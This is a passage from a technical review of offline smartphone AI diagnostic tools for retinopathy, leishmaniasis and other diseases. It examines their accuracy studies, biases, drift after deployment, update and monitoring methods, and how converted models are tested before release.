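The software missed far more cases in Dominica than in India, and Dominica's interval doesn't overlap with those for Bangalore or the larger Mumbai study. Macular disease is part of the reason. The grader found 111 patients whose sight was at risk, and the software cleared 12 of them. All 12 had damage at the centre of the retina, and none had proliferative retinopathy. On review, Kemp and colleagues found that seven of the 12 had other macular conditions. The software doesn't check for these conditions, but a human grader refers patients who have them.

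However, macular disease accounts for only a few of the 40 referable cases that the software missed. The patients in Dominica had lived with diabetes for 12 years on average, compared with about six in the larger Mumbai study. The software version was also different, and the operators didn't get its prompts to retake poor pictures. The study can't separate the effects of these differences.

Measured accuracy also depends on the reference standard. When Kemp and colleagues used graders from the English national screening programme instead of the clinic's own, the software's specificity fell from 91.5% to 83.7% and its sensitivity rose slightly, also to 83.7%. The patients, pictures and software were the same. A difference of several points between two studies may therefore come from the graders alone.

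All five studies also had experts grade the same pictures that the software analysed. If a lesion lay outside the frame or was hidden by blur, both would miss it, and the study would count the patient as correctly cleared. The published sensitivity therefore measures agreement with an expert looking at a phone picture, and it can be higher than the share of diseased patients the tool would find.

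The patients tested in Liberia explain much of the large apparent improvement in specificity, to 99.7%. Only 80 of the 1,357 people in the main group knew they had diabetes, and most of the others had no diabetic eye damage that the software could confuse with referable disease. In Mumbai, 55 of the 136 false alarms were in patients with mild retinopathy, just below the cut-off for referral. The developers had left mild cases out of the training images, so the software had no examples from just below the cut-off to learn from.

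Sam and colleagues planned for 139 people with referable disease but found only 11, so one more missed case would have lowered the sensitivity from 91% to 82%. They acknowledge that their sensitivity estimate is imprecise. The specificity estimate is precise, but it applies to general outpatients, and a clinic that screens only people with diabetes should expect more false alarms.

The Bangalore study has a different weakness, because the developers had already used 1,054 pictures from the same hospital to adjust the formula that combines the two networks' scores. None of those pictures appeared in the study, but the camera operators, lighting and type of patient were probably similar. A hospital that had contributed nothing to the software would have been a harder test.

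### Patients whose pictures nobody can read

Every figure in the table leaves out patients whose pictures the human graders couldn't read. This is reasonable for measuring the software, because those pictures have no reference grade to compare with. But a screening service still has to do something about those patients, so the figures are a poor measure of how well a service works.

Kemp and colleagues report results with and without the 52 patients for whom neither eye was readable. The programme refers anybody whose pictures are unreadable, because a cataract or a scar on the cornea may be the cause. Comparing the two sets of results shows that the software flagged 32 of these patients and cleared the other 20. Including all 52 lowers the sensitivity from 81.4% to 77.5%.

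In normal use the software would have prompted the operator to retake those pictures, and some of the new ones would have been readable. But it gives a diagnosis even when the picture is poor. In Bangalore, the specialists couldn't read the pictures of eight patients. The software marked six of the eight as poor quality and still gave a diagnosis for them. Sosale and colleagues advise referring any patient whose picture gets a quality warning. This works only if the health worker notices the warning and doesn't rely on the diagnosis next to it.

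Poor pictures can also cause false alarms. Sosale and colleagues report that when the first Mumbai team included pictures that had failed the software's quality check, sensitivity stayed the same but specificity dropped from 88.4% to 81.9%.

The largest losses were in Liberia, where about one in four of the 1,589 adults left without a result that the study could check. Of these, 232 had eye conditions that prevented a usable picture, mostly dense cataracts, and 159 had pictures of both eyes that the graders couldn't read. People with known diabetes most needed the test, but 35% of those who stayed in the main group had no readable picture of either eye, compared with 10% of everyone else in the group. The people with diabetes were older on average, and age brings cataracts and smaller pupils.

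At least one patient with an unreadable picture had referable disease, which doctors found by examining the eye directly. There may have been others, since most patients the team referred to the eye clinic never went.

Widening the pupils with drops gives better pictures, but it takes time and temporarily blurs the patient's vision. Both were reasons patients refused the test in Mumbai. A programme can therefore lose people because their pictures are unreadable or because they refuse the drops, and a published sensitivity includes neither group.

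### Offline against online in Yucatán

Wroblewski, Sanchez-Buenfil and colleagues compared an offline system, Medios, with an online one, EyeArt, in *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Smartphone-Based Fundus Photography and Deep-Learning Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2019, they screened 248 patients in Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula, many of whom had long-standing poor vision, and took 2,130 pictures with two Remidio cameras. They later ran the same pictures through both systems. The reference standard combined masked grading of the pictures with the results of a clinical examination, which is stronger than grading alone. By that standard, 129 patients had some degree of retinopathy and 119 had none.

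| | Patients assessed | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medios, all patients | 248 | 94% (88–97%) | 94% (88–98%) |
| EyeArt, all it could assess | 156 | 94% (86–98%) | 86% (77–93%) |
| Medios, same patients as EyeArt | 110 | 99% (93–100%) | 88% (73–97%) |
| EyeArt, same patients as Medios | 110 | 95% (87–99%) | 88% (73–97%) |

The first two rows describe different groups of patients, so they don't show that the offline system raises fewer false alarms. On the same 110 patients, the two systems had equal specificity and a small gap in sensitivity. The percentages and intervals fit about 76 people with retinopathy, of whom Medios missed one and EyeArt four, a difference that could easily be chance. There is no sign in this study that a patient would do worse with the offline system, but the study is too small to rule out a modest difference in either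 direction.

The two tools differed more clearly in how many patients they could assess. Medios gave an answer for every patient, while EyeArt could not assess 92, mainly because of mistakes by the photographers. Whether that favours Medios depends on how accurate its extra answers were. It missed about eight cases of retinopathy among all 248 patients and about one among the 110. That leaves roughly seven missed among the other 53 people with retinopathy, a sensitivity near 87%. These estimates come from rounded percentages, but they suggest that Medios was less reliable on patients whose pictures were harder to use.

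The researchers ran both systems after the fieldwork, so nobody could retake a picture. In a clinic with a connection, staff might have taken a better photograph if EyeArt had rejected the first one while the patient was still there. The study compares the two classifiers on a fixed set of pictures, but it doesn't test the main practical advantage of offline inference, which is that it works where EyeArt can't run.

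Medios was also tested on detecting any retinopathy, including mild cases. It detected 83% of these cases in Bangalore and 94% in Yucatán. Many of the Yucatán patients already had poor eyesight, and some probably had advanced disease, which is easier to see.

### Three eye diseases from one picture

Newer versions of Medios also look for glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, and age-related macular degeneration, which destroys central vision. Ophthalmology Times' *Offline smartphone AI accurately detects DR, glaucoma, and AMD in real-world study* (2026) reports a test at the National Institute of Ophthalmology in Pune, India. Between May and December 2024, the researchers enrolled 193 adults who had one of the three diseases or a normal retina. Two ophthalmologists graded pictures from a Zeiss clinic camera, and the software analysed pictures from the phone-based camera. This is a better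 reference standard than most of the earlier studies used, because the experts' pictures were sharper than the software's.

| Task | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three diseases | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| Glaucoma | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Macular degeneration | 88.9% | 97.5% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 84.6% | 99.0% |

Sensitivity is highest in the first row because the task is easier: flagging an eye with diabetic retinopathy counts as correct even if the software names the wrong disease. In unclear cases, the software can also answer "either DR or AMD". The first row is the relevant one for a health worker deciding whom to send to an eye doctor. The last row, where the software missed 12 of 78, is more relevant to a clinic that screens only people with diabetes.

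Even the first row probably overstates the tool's accuracy. The researchers chose people who clearly belonged in one of four groups and left out unreadable pictures. A normal clinic also sees people with faint early changes, scars, rare diseases or two problems at once. Choosing clear-cut cases leads to selection bias, in which the people in a study differ from those the tool will be used on. This usually raises both sensitivity and specificity, because it excludes the patients who are hardest to classify.

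### Leishmaniasis in the Brazilian Amazon

Okita and colleagues' leishmaniasis app is one of the few offline skin tools that researchers have tried on patients. Between November 2024 and January 2025, staff at two referral centres used seven Moto G34 and iPhone 11 phones to photograph 386 lesions on 217 adults. The app flagged 85 of 92 leishmaniasis lesions, a sensitivity of 92% (confidence interval roughly 85% to 96%). It cleared 40 of the 114 other lesions, a specificity of 35%.

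At a prevalence of 10%, the tool would flag about two thirds of the people it examined. A flag would add little to what a health worker knew, since it would raise the chance of leishmaniasis only from 10% to about 14%. A negative result would be more useful, since it would lower the chance to about 2%.

Okita and colleagues also report a specificity of 42% for what they call the ideal-world scenario, which excludes 69 lesions whose diagnoses were missing from the training images. A health worker couldn't exclude those lesions without already knowing the diagnoses, so the 35% for all 114 lesions is more realistic. Some false alarms would still help the patient. For instance, the app flagged more than half of the leprosy lesions, and people with leprosy need a doctor too.

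These figures exclude 145 of the 351 lesions (41%) that remained after the researchers removed duplicates and poor pictures, because those 145 had no final diagnosis. This creates a risk of verification bias, which arises when cases with a confirmed diagnosis differ from cases without one. Doctors ordered laboratory tests as they thought necessary, so a lesion that looked harmless may have been less likely to get a firm diagnosis.

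As a hypothetical example, suppose 30 of the 145 lesions were leishmaniasis and the app missed 10 of them, but it correctly ruled out the disease in 75 of the other 115. Sensitivity over all 351 lesions would be 86% instead of 92%, and specificity would be 50% instead of 35%. The true figures could be better or worse than the published ones. Testing every lesion, or at least a random sample of those doctors would normally leave untested, would resolve this uncertainty.

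The patients had also all reached a referral centre, whereas a community health worker would see many more insect bites, boils and minor wounds. The app tended to flag kinds of lesion that were missing from its training images, so it might raise even more false alarms in a village. Of the seven staff who answered a questionnaire, three said the app made triage and referral slightly easier, three said moderately easier and one saw no benefit.

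### Other tools, and whether they ran on a phone

"Smartphone-based" in a paper's title often describes only the camera. *Accuracy of portable artificial intelligence-supported fundus camera* (Alves, Lavinsky and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a device on 134 patients in southern Brazil. The device uses a phone to photograph the retina but sends the pictures to a cloud service, so its accuracy is not evidence about classifiers that run offline.

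*Artificial intelligence algorithm for real-time detection and counting of Trypanosoma cruzi parasites* describes software that runs on a phone and detects the parasite that causes Chagas disease, an infection common in Latin America. The user attaches the phone to a microscope and moves a blood smear under the lens while the software marks parasites on the screen. The researchers tried it on three smears in a laboratory. They recorded a miss when the user spotted a parasite that the software had not marked, so they would not have counted a parasite that both overlooked. Three smears are enough to show that the software works in real time, but far too few to estimate how many patients it would misdiagnose.

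Lee, Gual-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy*, used phone photographs but ran their model on a workstation with a powerful graphics card. The model has about 32 million parameters and processes images of 1,300 by 1,300 pixels, so a developer would have to convert and retest it before using it on a phone. Its best run had 88.2% sensitivity and 92.2% specificity.

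The blood came from infected mice. The researchers had no parasite-free smears, so they cut each picture into quarters and treated the quarters without a visible parasite as negative. The specificity is therefore weak evidence of how often the model would flag a healthy person.

There is more evidence for malaria, but most of it can't be applied to phones. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Malaria Diagnostic* combines ten studies and finds a sensitivity of 89.2% and a specificity of 89.7%. The studies cover several kinds of device, including dedicated microscopy machines. One such machine, miLab, had a sensitivity of 92.1% and a specificity of 89.4% against ordinary microscopy on 400 samples in *Automated microscopy for malaria diagnosis in a reference laboratory in nonendemic settings*. It controls its own optics and runs on fixed hardware, so it avoids most of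 the variation that phones introduce.

*A Real‐Time Mobile AI‐Assisted System for Skin Disease Prescreening* describes a general skin screening app that runs fully on an Android phone. Its accuracy figures come from public picture collections, not from patients. It scored 99.2% on a collection covering seven conditions and 71.4% on a smaller one of skin lesions. The researchers trained the model separately on each collection, so neither score shows how well it would do on unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

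The higher score also needs checking, because the paper reports 563 correctly classified dermatofibromas (harmless skin nodules) but the test set contained only 436. The test images for the 71.4% figure included eight melanomas, so each one missed would lower melanoma sensitivity by 12.5 percentage points.

### One phone, and sometimes the maker's help

Medios comes with its own camera, and its developers know the lens, the light source and the phone. This protects it from some of the differences between phones that Cidon and colleagues measured. For the same reason, we can infer almost nothing from eight years of Medios results about an app that people download to whatever phone they own. Even Medios has changed phones since Sosale and colleagues tested it on an iPhone 6, and later versions run on different chips.

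Okita and colleagues used two phone models and recorded which one took each picture, but they don't report accuracy for each. Even if they had, only a very large difference would have been detectable, because the 92 leishmaniasis lesions were split between the two phones.

Makers have been involved in these studies to varying degrees. In Dominica, Remidio gave technical support but had no part in the design, analysis or writing. Jain and colleagues state that they had no financial interest in the product. For glaucoma, Remidio researchers worked with the hospital's doctors on a prospective study of the offline tool, according to L V Prasad Eye Institute's *AI Screening for Glaucoma*. Such cooperation is often the only way to get access to a new tool, and it doesn't make the results wrong, but it can influence choices such as which pictures count as readable. The lowest sensitivity for referable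 disease came from Dominica, where the maker had no part in the analysis, but one study isn't enough to show that this was the reason.

Sam and colleagues could not get full details of the age, sex and ethnicity of the people whose images were used to train Medios, because the maker treats this information as proprietary. They therefore couldn't judge in advance whether the software suited Liberian patients, and their 11 cases were too few to show whether it did.

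### What happened to the patients

None of these studies shows that an offline classifier saved anyone's sight or helped cure an infection sooner. Detecting a disease helps only if the patient then gets treatment, which better software cannot ensure. In Liberia, the team referred 739 people to an eye clinic for any eye problem or an unreadable picture, and 218 (29.5%) went.

A trial in Punjab comes closest to measuring the effect on patients. Chauhan, Vale and colleagues (2025), in *Reach and implementation of human and AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening models*, enrolled 600 people with diabetes in three groups of 200. Staff screened one group at a local health centre with a desktop camera, and human graders read the pictures. Optometrists screened the second group at home with the Remidio camera and Medios. The third group got the usual counselling and referral to the district hospital.

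Of those invited, 13% declined screening at home, compared with 40% at the health centre, which many said was too far away. Ordinary care, which also required no trip for screening, had a 13% refusal rate too, so the lower rate for home screening was probably due more to the home visit than to the software. Home visits took longer, at 48 minutes per person against 28 at the health centre, and the team saw eight people a day instead of 12.

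The trial also gave up the main benefit of an offline tool, which is that patients can learn the result while the optometrist is still in the house. As a sensible precaution in a trial, human graders checked every picture the software had analysed, and village health workers delivered the reports within seven days. The researchers telephoned everyone a month later to ask whether they had gone to the hospital. They are reporting the effects of the screening separately from its reach, and those results will be the first here to show whether people screened with the phone were more likely to see an eye doctor than people who received ordinary care.

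## What happens to an offline model as time passes?

Most of the studies above observed a tool for weeks or months, but a health service may rely on it for years. The model's weights stay the same, while the patients, the diseases in circulation, the phones and their software change. Such a change is called drift when it makes the model less accurate. The health worker can't tell from an offline app that drift has occurred, because the app still shows one of the same two messages.

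### New patients and new diseases

A tool can become less useful even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If a treatment campaign makes a disease rarer, for example, a larger share of the tool's positive results will be false.

The scores can also shift. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 test of Google's mammogram classifier at 12 London sites, where it did not affect anyone's care. The researchers had set its threshold on mammograms from 2016. The classifier flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women at the two screening services, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers adjusted the threshold, and the classifier's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

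The classifier still separated cancers from healthy breasts as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98, but the old threshold no longer suited its scores. The researchers could see this within two weeks because a human read the same mammograms and the results came back to them, neither of which happens with an offline phone in a village.

A new disease is harder to deal with, because the model has no category for it. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tracked a chest X-ray classifier at a Canadian hospital group as COVID-19 arrived. Its average AUROC for 14 known findings hardly changed during the first wave. COVID-19 wasn't one of the 14, so the average could stay steady even as more patients had a disease the classifier couldn't identify.

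In *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs*, Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues (2021) tested a broader classifier that only sorts X-rays into normal and abnormal. Its training images included no known cases of tuberculosis or COVID-19. It detected tuberculosis well, with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.97 on two test sets, but reached only 0.68 and 0.65 on COVID-19. At a threshold that kept false alarms low, it flagged 23% and 17% of the COVID-19 cases.

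Part of that failure comes from the disease and the test. Radiologists flagged only about half of the same COVID-19 cases, and many patients without COVID-19 had other abnormalities that the classifier correctly flagged. Still, no one could have predicted the poor result on COVID-19 from the good one on tuberculosis.

A new or unfamiliar disease can also cause false alarms, as leprosy did for the leishmaniasis app in the Amazon.

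### New cameras and new software

When a clinic replaces a broken phone, the model receives pictures from a different camera. A new device can make a large difference, as it did in mammography, where Kelly and colleagues' classifier flagged 10.9% of women on a newer machine, compared with 6.3% on an older one from the same manufacturer. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) found large differences between three machines in a Swiss screening programme and tested whether each needed its own threshold.

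The same machine can produce different pictures after a software update. In one Scottish breast screening service, four mammography units received a software upgrade at different times. Before the upgrades, an AI product flagged between 8% and 13% of women each month. Afterwards it flagged between 24% and 39%, although the AI hadn't changed and the first human reader's rate stayed in much the same range. A phone's image signal processor also depends on software, so a system update could similarly change photographs of skin or retinas.

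The medical literature more often reports crashes after phone updates. *Development of mHealth system for supporting self-management and remote consultation of skincare* describes a skin-care app whose camera function worked on Android 2 but failed on Android 4, because the newer system ran its tasks faster and out of step with the camera. *Ecological Momentary Assessment in Behavioral Research* reports that updates from phone carriers broke the app used in a year-long health study at least twice, and only reinstalling the software fixed it. Researchers can't always refuse an update. *Evaluation of automated anthropometrics produced by smartphone-based machine learning* reports that forced security updates moved a Samsung phone from Android 11 to 12 before the tests were over.

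A change in the runtime could alter a model's answers without causing a crash or any other visible fault. Some apps contain their own copy of LiteRT, while others use a shared copy in Google Play services, a background component found on most Android phones. Using the shared copy makes an app up to 8 megabytes smaller. Google sends fixes and speed improvements to the shared copy in phases, so the code that runs a medical model can change even when the app's developer has released nothing.

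The backend that runs an offline model can change too. Android's Neural Networks API (NNAPI) used to be a common route to a phone's accelerator chips. Its code can receive updates between Android releases, according to the Android Open Source Project's *NNAPI Runtime*. Google's *NNAPI Migration Guide* says that Android 15 deprecated NNAPI, meaning developers should move to an alternative. Gherasim and García Sánchez expected the second version of LiteRT to be incompatible with older apps. Google now says that apps built for the first version will keep working on the shared runtime, though the first version's developer kits receive only critical security fixes.

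A developer can avoid most of this by including the runtime in the app and running the model only on the CPU, but every fix to the runtime then requires an app update.

A phone that never goes online avoids nearly all software drift, though the patients it is used on still change. Phones that connect occasionally may be at greater risk, because a system update can arrive while the medical app's own update fails or waits for a better connection.

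### How a correction reaches a phone

An update channel is how a corrected model, app or warning reaches phones in use. Usually this is an app store. The developer uploads a new version, and each phone downloads it when it is online and its settings allow.

An offline model may be included in the app or downloaded separately. In *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications* (2022), 46% of updates to AI apps changed the model. The other 54% could still have changed the preprocessing code or the decision threshold, so an app's answers may change even if its model file stays the same.

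Two phones with the same app version may hold different model files. *Unlocking Peak Performance on Qualcomm NPU with LiteRT* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) describes how a developer can compile a model separately for each type of chip and have Google Play send each phone the matching file. If the NPU is unavailable, the runtime can switch to the GPU or CPU automatically. A record of the app version alone therefore won't show which model file or processor produced a patient's result.

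Developers often release an update in stages to limit the damage from a bad one. In the process described in Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts*, the update goes to a randomly chosen percentage of users, which the developer can raise over time. If a fault appears, the developer can halt the release. This stops more users from getting the new version but doesn't restore the old one on phones that have already updated.

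### When the phone connects once a month, or never

Staged releases depend on phones reporting problems and receiving fixes quickly. In a hypothetical district with 200 phones, 120 connect every week, 50 every month and 30 never. Two weeks after a full release, the weekly phones should have the new version, about half of the monthly phones won't, and the 30 that never connect will still have whatever version was first installed. If the developer releases another fix the next week, the district could have three versions in use at once.

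Using different versions of a model at the same time causes trouble even if every version is good, because the same score may not mean the same thing in each. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* compares two versions of a tuberculosis X-ray tool in South Africa and Lesotho and finds that they need very different thresholds to reach the same sensitivity. If some clinics in a district ran one version and some ran the other, referring every patient above one fixed score would apply two different standards.

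Mixing model versions also distorts statistics. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that an older version of a mammogram classifier gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, and a newer version to 93.5%. A programme that pooled results during the changeover could record more top scores even if cancer had not become more common.

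Product recalls, like updates, need a connection. A developer can withdraw a dangerous app from the store, but the copies already on phones keep working. To warn an offline clinic, the health service has to telephone or visit, so it needs an up-to-date list of who holds each phone and which version is on it.

Phones that miss updates also keep known security flaws. Staying offline blocks many attacks, but malicious software can still arrive on a memory card, in an app copied from a colleague, or during the monthly connection.

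System updates can break medical apps, so updating everything at once isn't a complete answer. The FDA (2025), the US regulator of medical devices, warned that unsupported operating system updates could stop diabetes apps from sounding alerts. It advised patients to turn off automatic system updates, check with the manufacturer before updating, and test their alert settings at least once a month. The same advice would protect an imaging app from untested software, but it would also delay security fixes. Developers therefore need to test new system versions quickly so that clinics don't have to wait long to update.

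### Why nobody notices a fall in accuracy

Suppose a tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, so it misses twice as many patients. To notice, somebody has to collect confirmed cases of the disease and count how many the tool flagged. The number of cases needed is roughly:

n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. With sensitivities of 0.9 and 0.8, the fraction is about 0.69/0.01, so n is about 69. Among 69 cases, the tool should flag about 62 if its sensitivity is still 0.9 and about 55 if it has fallen to 0.8. The alarm would sound if the tool flagged about 58 or fewer.

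Most patients don't have the disease, so finding 69 cases means testing many more people. These are the figures for a clinic that tests 20 patients a week:

| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cases needed | Patients and time at 10% prevalence | Patients and time at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 690 patients, 35 weeks | 3,450 patients, 3.3 years |
| 90% to 85% | 253 | 2,530 patients, 2.4 years | 12,650 patients, 12 years |

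The table assumes that every patient gets a reliable diagnosis, including those the tool cleared. In practice, cleared patients usually go home without further testing. If only flagged patients have a follow-up test, every confirmed case is one the tool flagged, so its measured sensitivity is 100% no matter how many cases it misses. The Liberian study found that even flagged patients are hard to follow up.

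Twenty such clinics could together collect results from 690 patients in under two weeks. Pooling these results works if all the clinics' tools deteriorate together, for example because a new disease has spread through the district. If the cause is a system update on one make of phone, results from the unaffected phones will hide most of the fall in performance.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats monitoring as a formal statistical test. It acknowledges that confirmed diagnoses are slow and expensive to collect, and suggests substitutes such as laboratory results, billing codes or earlier outcomes. A district laboratory's register could serve this purpose for leishmaniasis, but it would omit people who were never sent for a test, most of whom the tool had cleared.

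### Monitoring without diagnoses

Even when the correct answers are unknown, an app can record the date, score, image-quality result, phone model and backend for each patient, along with the versions of the app, model, runtime and operating system. Records for 1,000 patients would take less than a megabyte, so the phone could upload them over a weak connection. The pictures might take about 3 gigabytes, and sending them raises questions of consent and privacy. A small random sample would be easier to send, and an expert could check it for poor focus or unusual lesions.

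Google collects error codes, device details and performance figures from phones that use its shared runtime, but not the input images. These records can reveal software faults but not wrong diagnoses, so the app's developer needs a separate log. If phones upload that log monthly, even a sudden fault could go unnoticed for weeks.

The simplest statistic is the share of patients the tool flags. It reveals large changes such as the one in London, but it is almost useless for detecting a fall in sensitivity. With 10% prevalence and 85% specificity, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% lowers the share only from 22.5% to 21.5%. Detecting that change would take about 10,700 patients, or ten years at 20 a week. A fall in prevalence from 10% to 8.7% would lower the share by the same amount.

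Changes in image quality can reveal a problem much faster. If the share of rejected pictures jumps from 10% to 30% after a clinic gets a new phone, about 25 patients are enough to show the increase. The cause might be a dirty lens, poor lighting or the new camera, so somebody still has to ask the clinic.

More complex methods compare whole batches of pictures and scores with earlier batches. Kore and colleagues used a second network to summarise each X-ray as a list of numbers, added the classifier's own outputs, and tested whether the new batch differed from the old one. The method detected the arrival of COVID-19, with a delay, whereas average AUROC did not. But it needed large batches. With 500 images, it never flagged an artificial increase in the share of men. With 4,000, it did so only after the researchers replaced 40% of the batch with men's X-rays. A clinic that takes 20 pictures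 a week would need almost four years to collect 4,000.

The method's sensitivity also depended on the new patients' ages. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alert, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. Monitoring can therefore work less well for some groups than others. Kore and colleagues could not explain the pattern.

An alarm doesn't prove that patients are getting worse answers, either. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing their brightness, and ran them through two classifiers. An alarm based on the classifiers' internal numbers went off for 97% of the changes, and one based on their outputs went off for 52%. The researchers also changed the internal numbers in six ways that left the outputs untouched, so no patient's result would have changed. The first alarm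 still went off all six times, and the second never did.

The average shift in the output probabilities was the best guide to how much less accurate those probabilities had become. The internal numbers were a better guide to other measures of harm, including AUROC. The changes were artificial and both classifiers had fallen short of the researchers' minimum accuracy, so the experiment is better evidence of what triggers alarms than of how well alarms would work in clinics. A sensible use of an alarm is to prompt a check against real diagnoses rather than to withdraw a tool automatically.

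*Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) simulated several hospitals using one model and found that monitoring each site's scores separately detected drift better than pooling them, improving the F1 score for detection by 1.4% to 10.3%. Where sites had no reference data of their own, the best method reached an F1 score of 74.3%. A phone could check for drift offline by storing a summary of its normal scores and comparing new scores with it. However, a district with 200 phones, each making one check a month at a 5% false-alarm rate, would get about ten false alarms every month.

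Apps that display a percentage need a further check, because probability calibration can worsen while accuracy stays the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a method that estimates this decline from summaries of new patients' data, such as their average risk score. The estimate relies on a statistical model built from earlier patients, so it may fail when the new patients are very different from them.

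### Unfamiliar images and reference images

Statistics about batches come too late for the patient being examined. An app can instead check each picture and decline to classify one that looks too different from the training images. A common method measures how far the model's internal numbers for the picture are from those for the training images. Another treats a low score for every category as a warning.

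In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021), Google researchers tested whether a classifier of skin photographs could recognise conditions outside its named categories as unfamiliar. Those categories covered 26 conditions, including acne, eczema and melanoma, and the test set also contained many others, such as chickenpox, syphilis and shingles. This approach suits offline phones because it needs neither a connection nor a diagnosis. It is weakest for new diseases that closely resemble old ones, because their pictures don't look unfamiliar. A strict setting also turns away patients whom the model would have classified correctly.

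Reference images can reveal changes in the software but not in the patients. The developer stores some picture files in the app with the scores the model should give them. The app classifies these files again every month and after every system update, and it warns the user if the scores have changed too much. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions*, used the same principle on a larger scale, running several versions of a tuberculosis X-ray tool on one fixed library of images from Vietnam. Cidon and colleagues also used it when they tested identical files on five phones and found the difference in JPEG decoding.

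The number of images needed depends on how common the changes are. If an update changes 4% of answers, as a change of processor did in Shin's experiment, the chance that at least one of n reference images gets a different answer is 1 − 0.96ⁿ. That chance reaches 95% at 74 images. At the 79 milliseconds per image that Gherasim and García Sánchez measured for a small network on one CPU core, the check would take about six seconds.

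Comparing a model's scores before and after an update would need fewer images than comparing its answers, because an update that changes a few answers usually shifts many scores slightly. INT8 scores should match exactly if the same code runs on the CPU, while FP32 scores need a small tolerance.

Testing the classifier on stored images doesn't involve the camera, so it can't detect a scratched lens or a change in the phone's image processing. To check for these, a health worker could photograph a printed colour card under the usual light, and the app could compare the colours and sharpness with earlier photographs of the card. Neither test measures how well the classifier works on new patients or diseases.

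### Replacing and retiring old versions

A supervisor who visits clinics can bring updates on a memory card, or copy them from phone to phone over Bluetooth or a local Wi-Fi link. The supervisor can also collect the old version's logs on the same visit. Phones updated this way get new versions only as often as the supervisor visits, and the method works best if the supervisor runs the reference images on the updated phone before leaving. A memory card can also carry a damaged or fake app, so the phone must check what it installs.

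A developer can limit how long an old version stays in use by giving it an expiry date, after which the app stops classifying until somebody renews it. If the period is 90 days, a faulty version can't stay in use for more than 90 days after its last renewal, even if the phone never receives the recall and nobody knows where it is.

The app's expiry period has to be long enough to allow for ordinary renewal failures. Suppose a phone tries to renew once a month, succeeds 70% of the time, and shuts the app down after three failures in a row. The chance of three failures is 0.3³, or 2.7%, so in a district with 200 phones, about five would lose the app at any renewal deadline though nothing was wrong with them. A clinic whose app has stopped may have no other test, and missing a disease for that reason is also harmful. Warnings in the weeks before expiry and a renewal code that a supervisor can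 read out over the telephone would reduce the problem. The app also has to guard against a wrong clock, since an offline phone whose battery has run flat may show an old date. It can store the latest date it has seen and reject any earlier one.

These measures are simple to build, but estimates of how well they work in clinics rest largely on judgement, because field studies of offline classifiers have concentrated on accuracy. A programme could test them cheaply by recording each month how many phones have the current version.

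### Lost, stolen and altered phones

A phone used for screening may hold hundreds of medical pictures, some with names or faces. A strong screen lock and encrypted storage protect them if the phone is lost or stolen, although a shared clinic phone often has a passcode that everybody knows. Remotely erasing a lost phone works only if it goes online. Keeping less on the phone is therefore safer. The app can store pictures in its own encrypted space instead of the ordinary gallery, leave out names, and delete each picture after a successful upload or a fixed number of days. Deleting pictures early removes evidence that could help explain a later error, so a programme has to choose how long to keep them.

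An offline model is hard to keep secret. Anybody who has the phone can try to copy the model file, and encryption makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, because the phone must decrypt the model to run it. Copying exposes the vendor's trade secrets, but the greater danger for patients is that somebody might alter the model or threshold and pass the changed app on to other clinics.

Digital signatures protect against this. The developer signs each release with a private key, and the phone uses a matching public key to check that nobody has changed the file. Android does this for apps and refuses an update whose signature doesn't match the installed version. A model that arrives separately, by download or memory card, needs its own check each time the app loads it. The app should also refuse to install an older release over a newer one, so that nobody can bring back a version the developer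 has withdrawn.

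## How should the shipped model be tested before release?

Developers usually measure accuracy on a workstation, in the software used to train the model. The version used on patients is a converted file that runs in different software on a different chip and classifies pictures from a phone camera. Each of these changes can reduce accuracy. A test of the original model would have missed the accuracy that Gherasim and García Sánchez's networks lost in conversion, the full-integer file that did no better than guessing, and the Qualcomm NPU that did not apply its model's scales.

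Li, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile AI Factory*, found a similar problem in language models. They converted the same trained weights to 4 bits in three ways and tested each version on sorting short requests into 151 categories. The smallest model scored 0.767 out of 1 in the llama.cpp engine. In another engine, MNN, it scored 0.659 with the default conversion and 0.747 with a more careful one. All three files count as "4-bit", but the default method rounds weights in larger blocks and doesn't keep sensitive layers at higher precision. Li and colleagues advise developers to score the exact file that each engine will run.

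This advice is easy to break. Li and colleagues themselves measured speed on different 4-bit files from the ones they scored, and did the scoring on a server GPU. *Edge-Optimized YOLOv11n Architecture for Offline Recognition of Nigerian Sign Language Alphanumeric Gestures* (Adeniyan, Afolayan and Johnson, 2026) gives the accuracy of an FP16 model in its summary, but the phones in its tests ran the FP32 version. The two versions scored almost the same, so the mismatch mattered little, but the gap could be large with an INT8 model.

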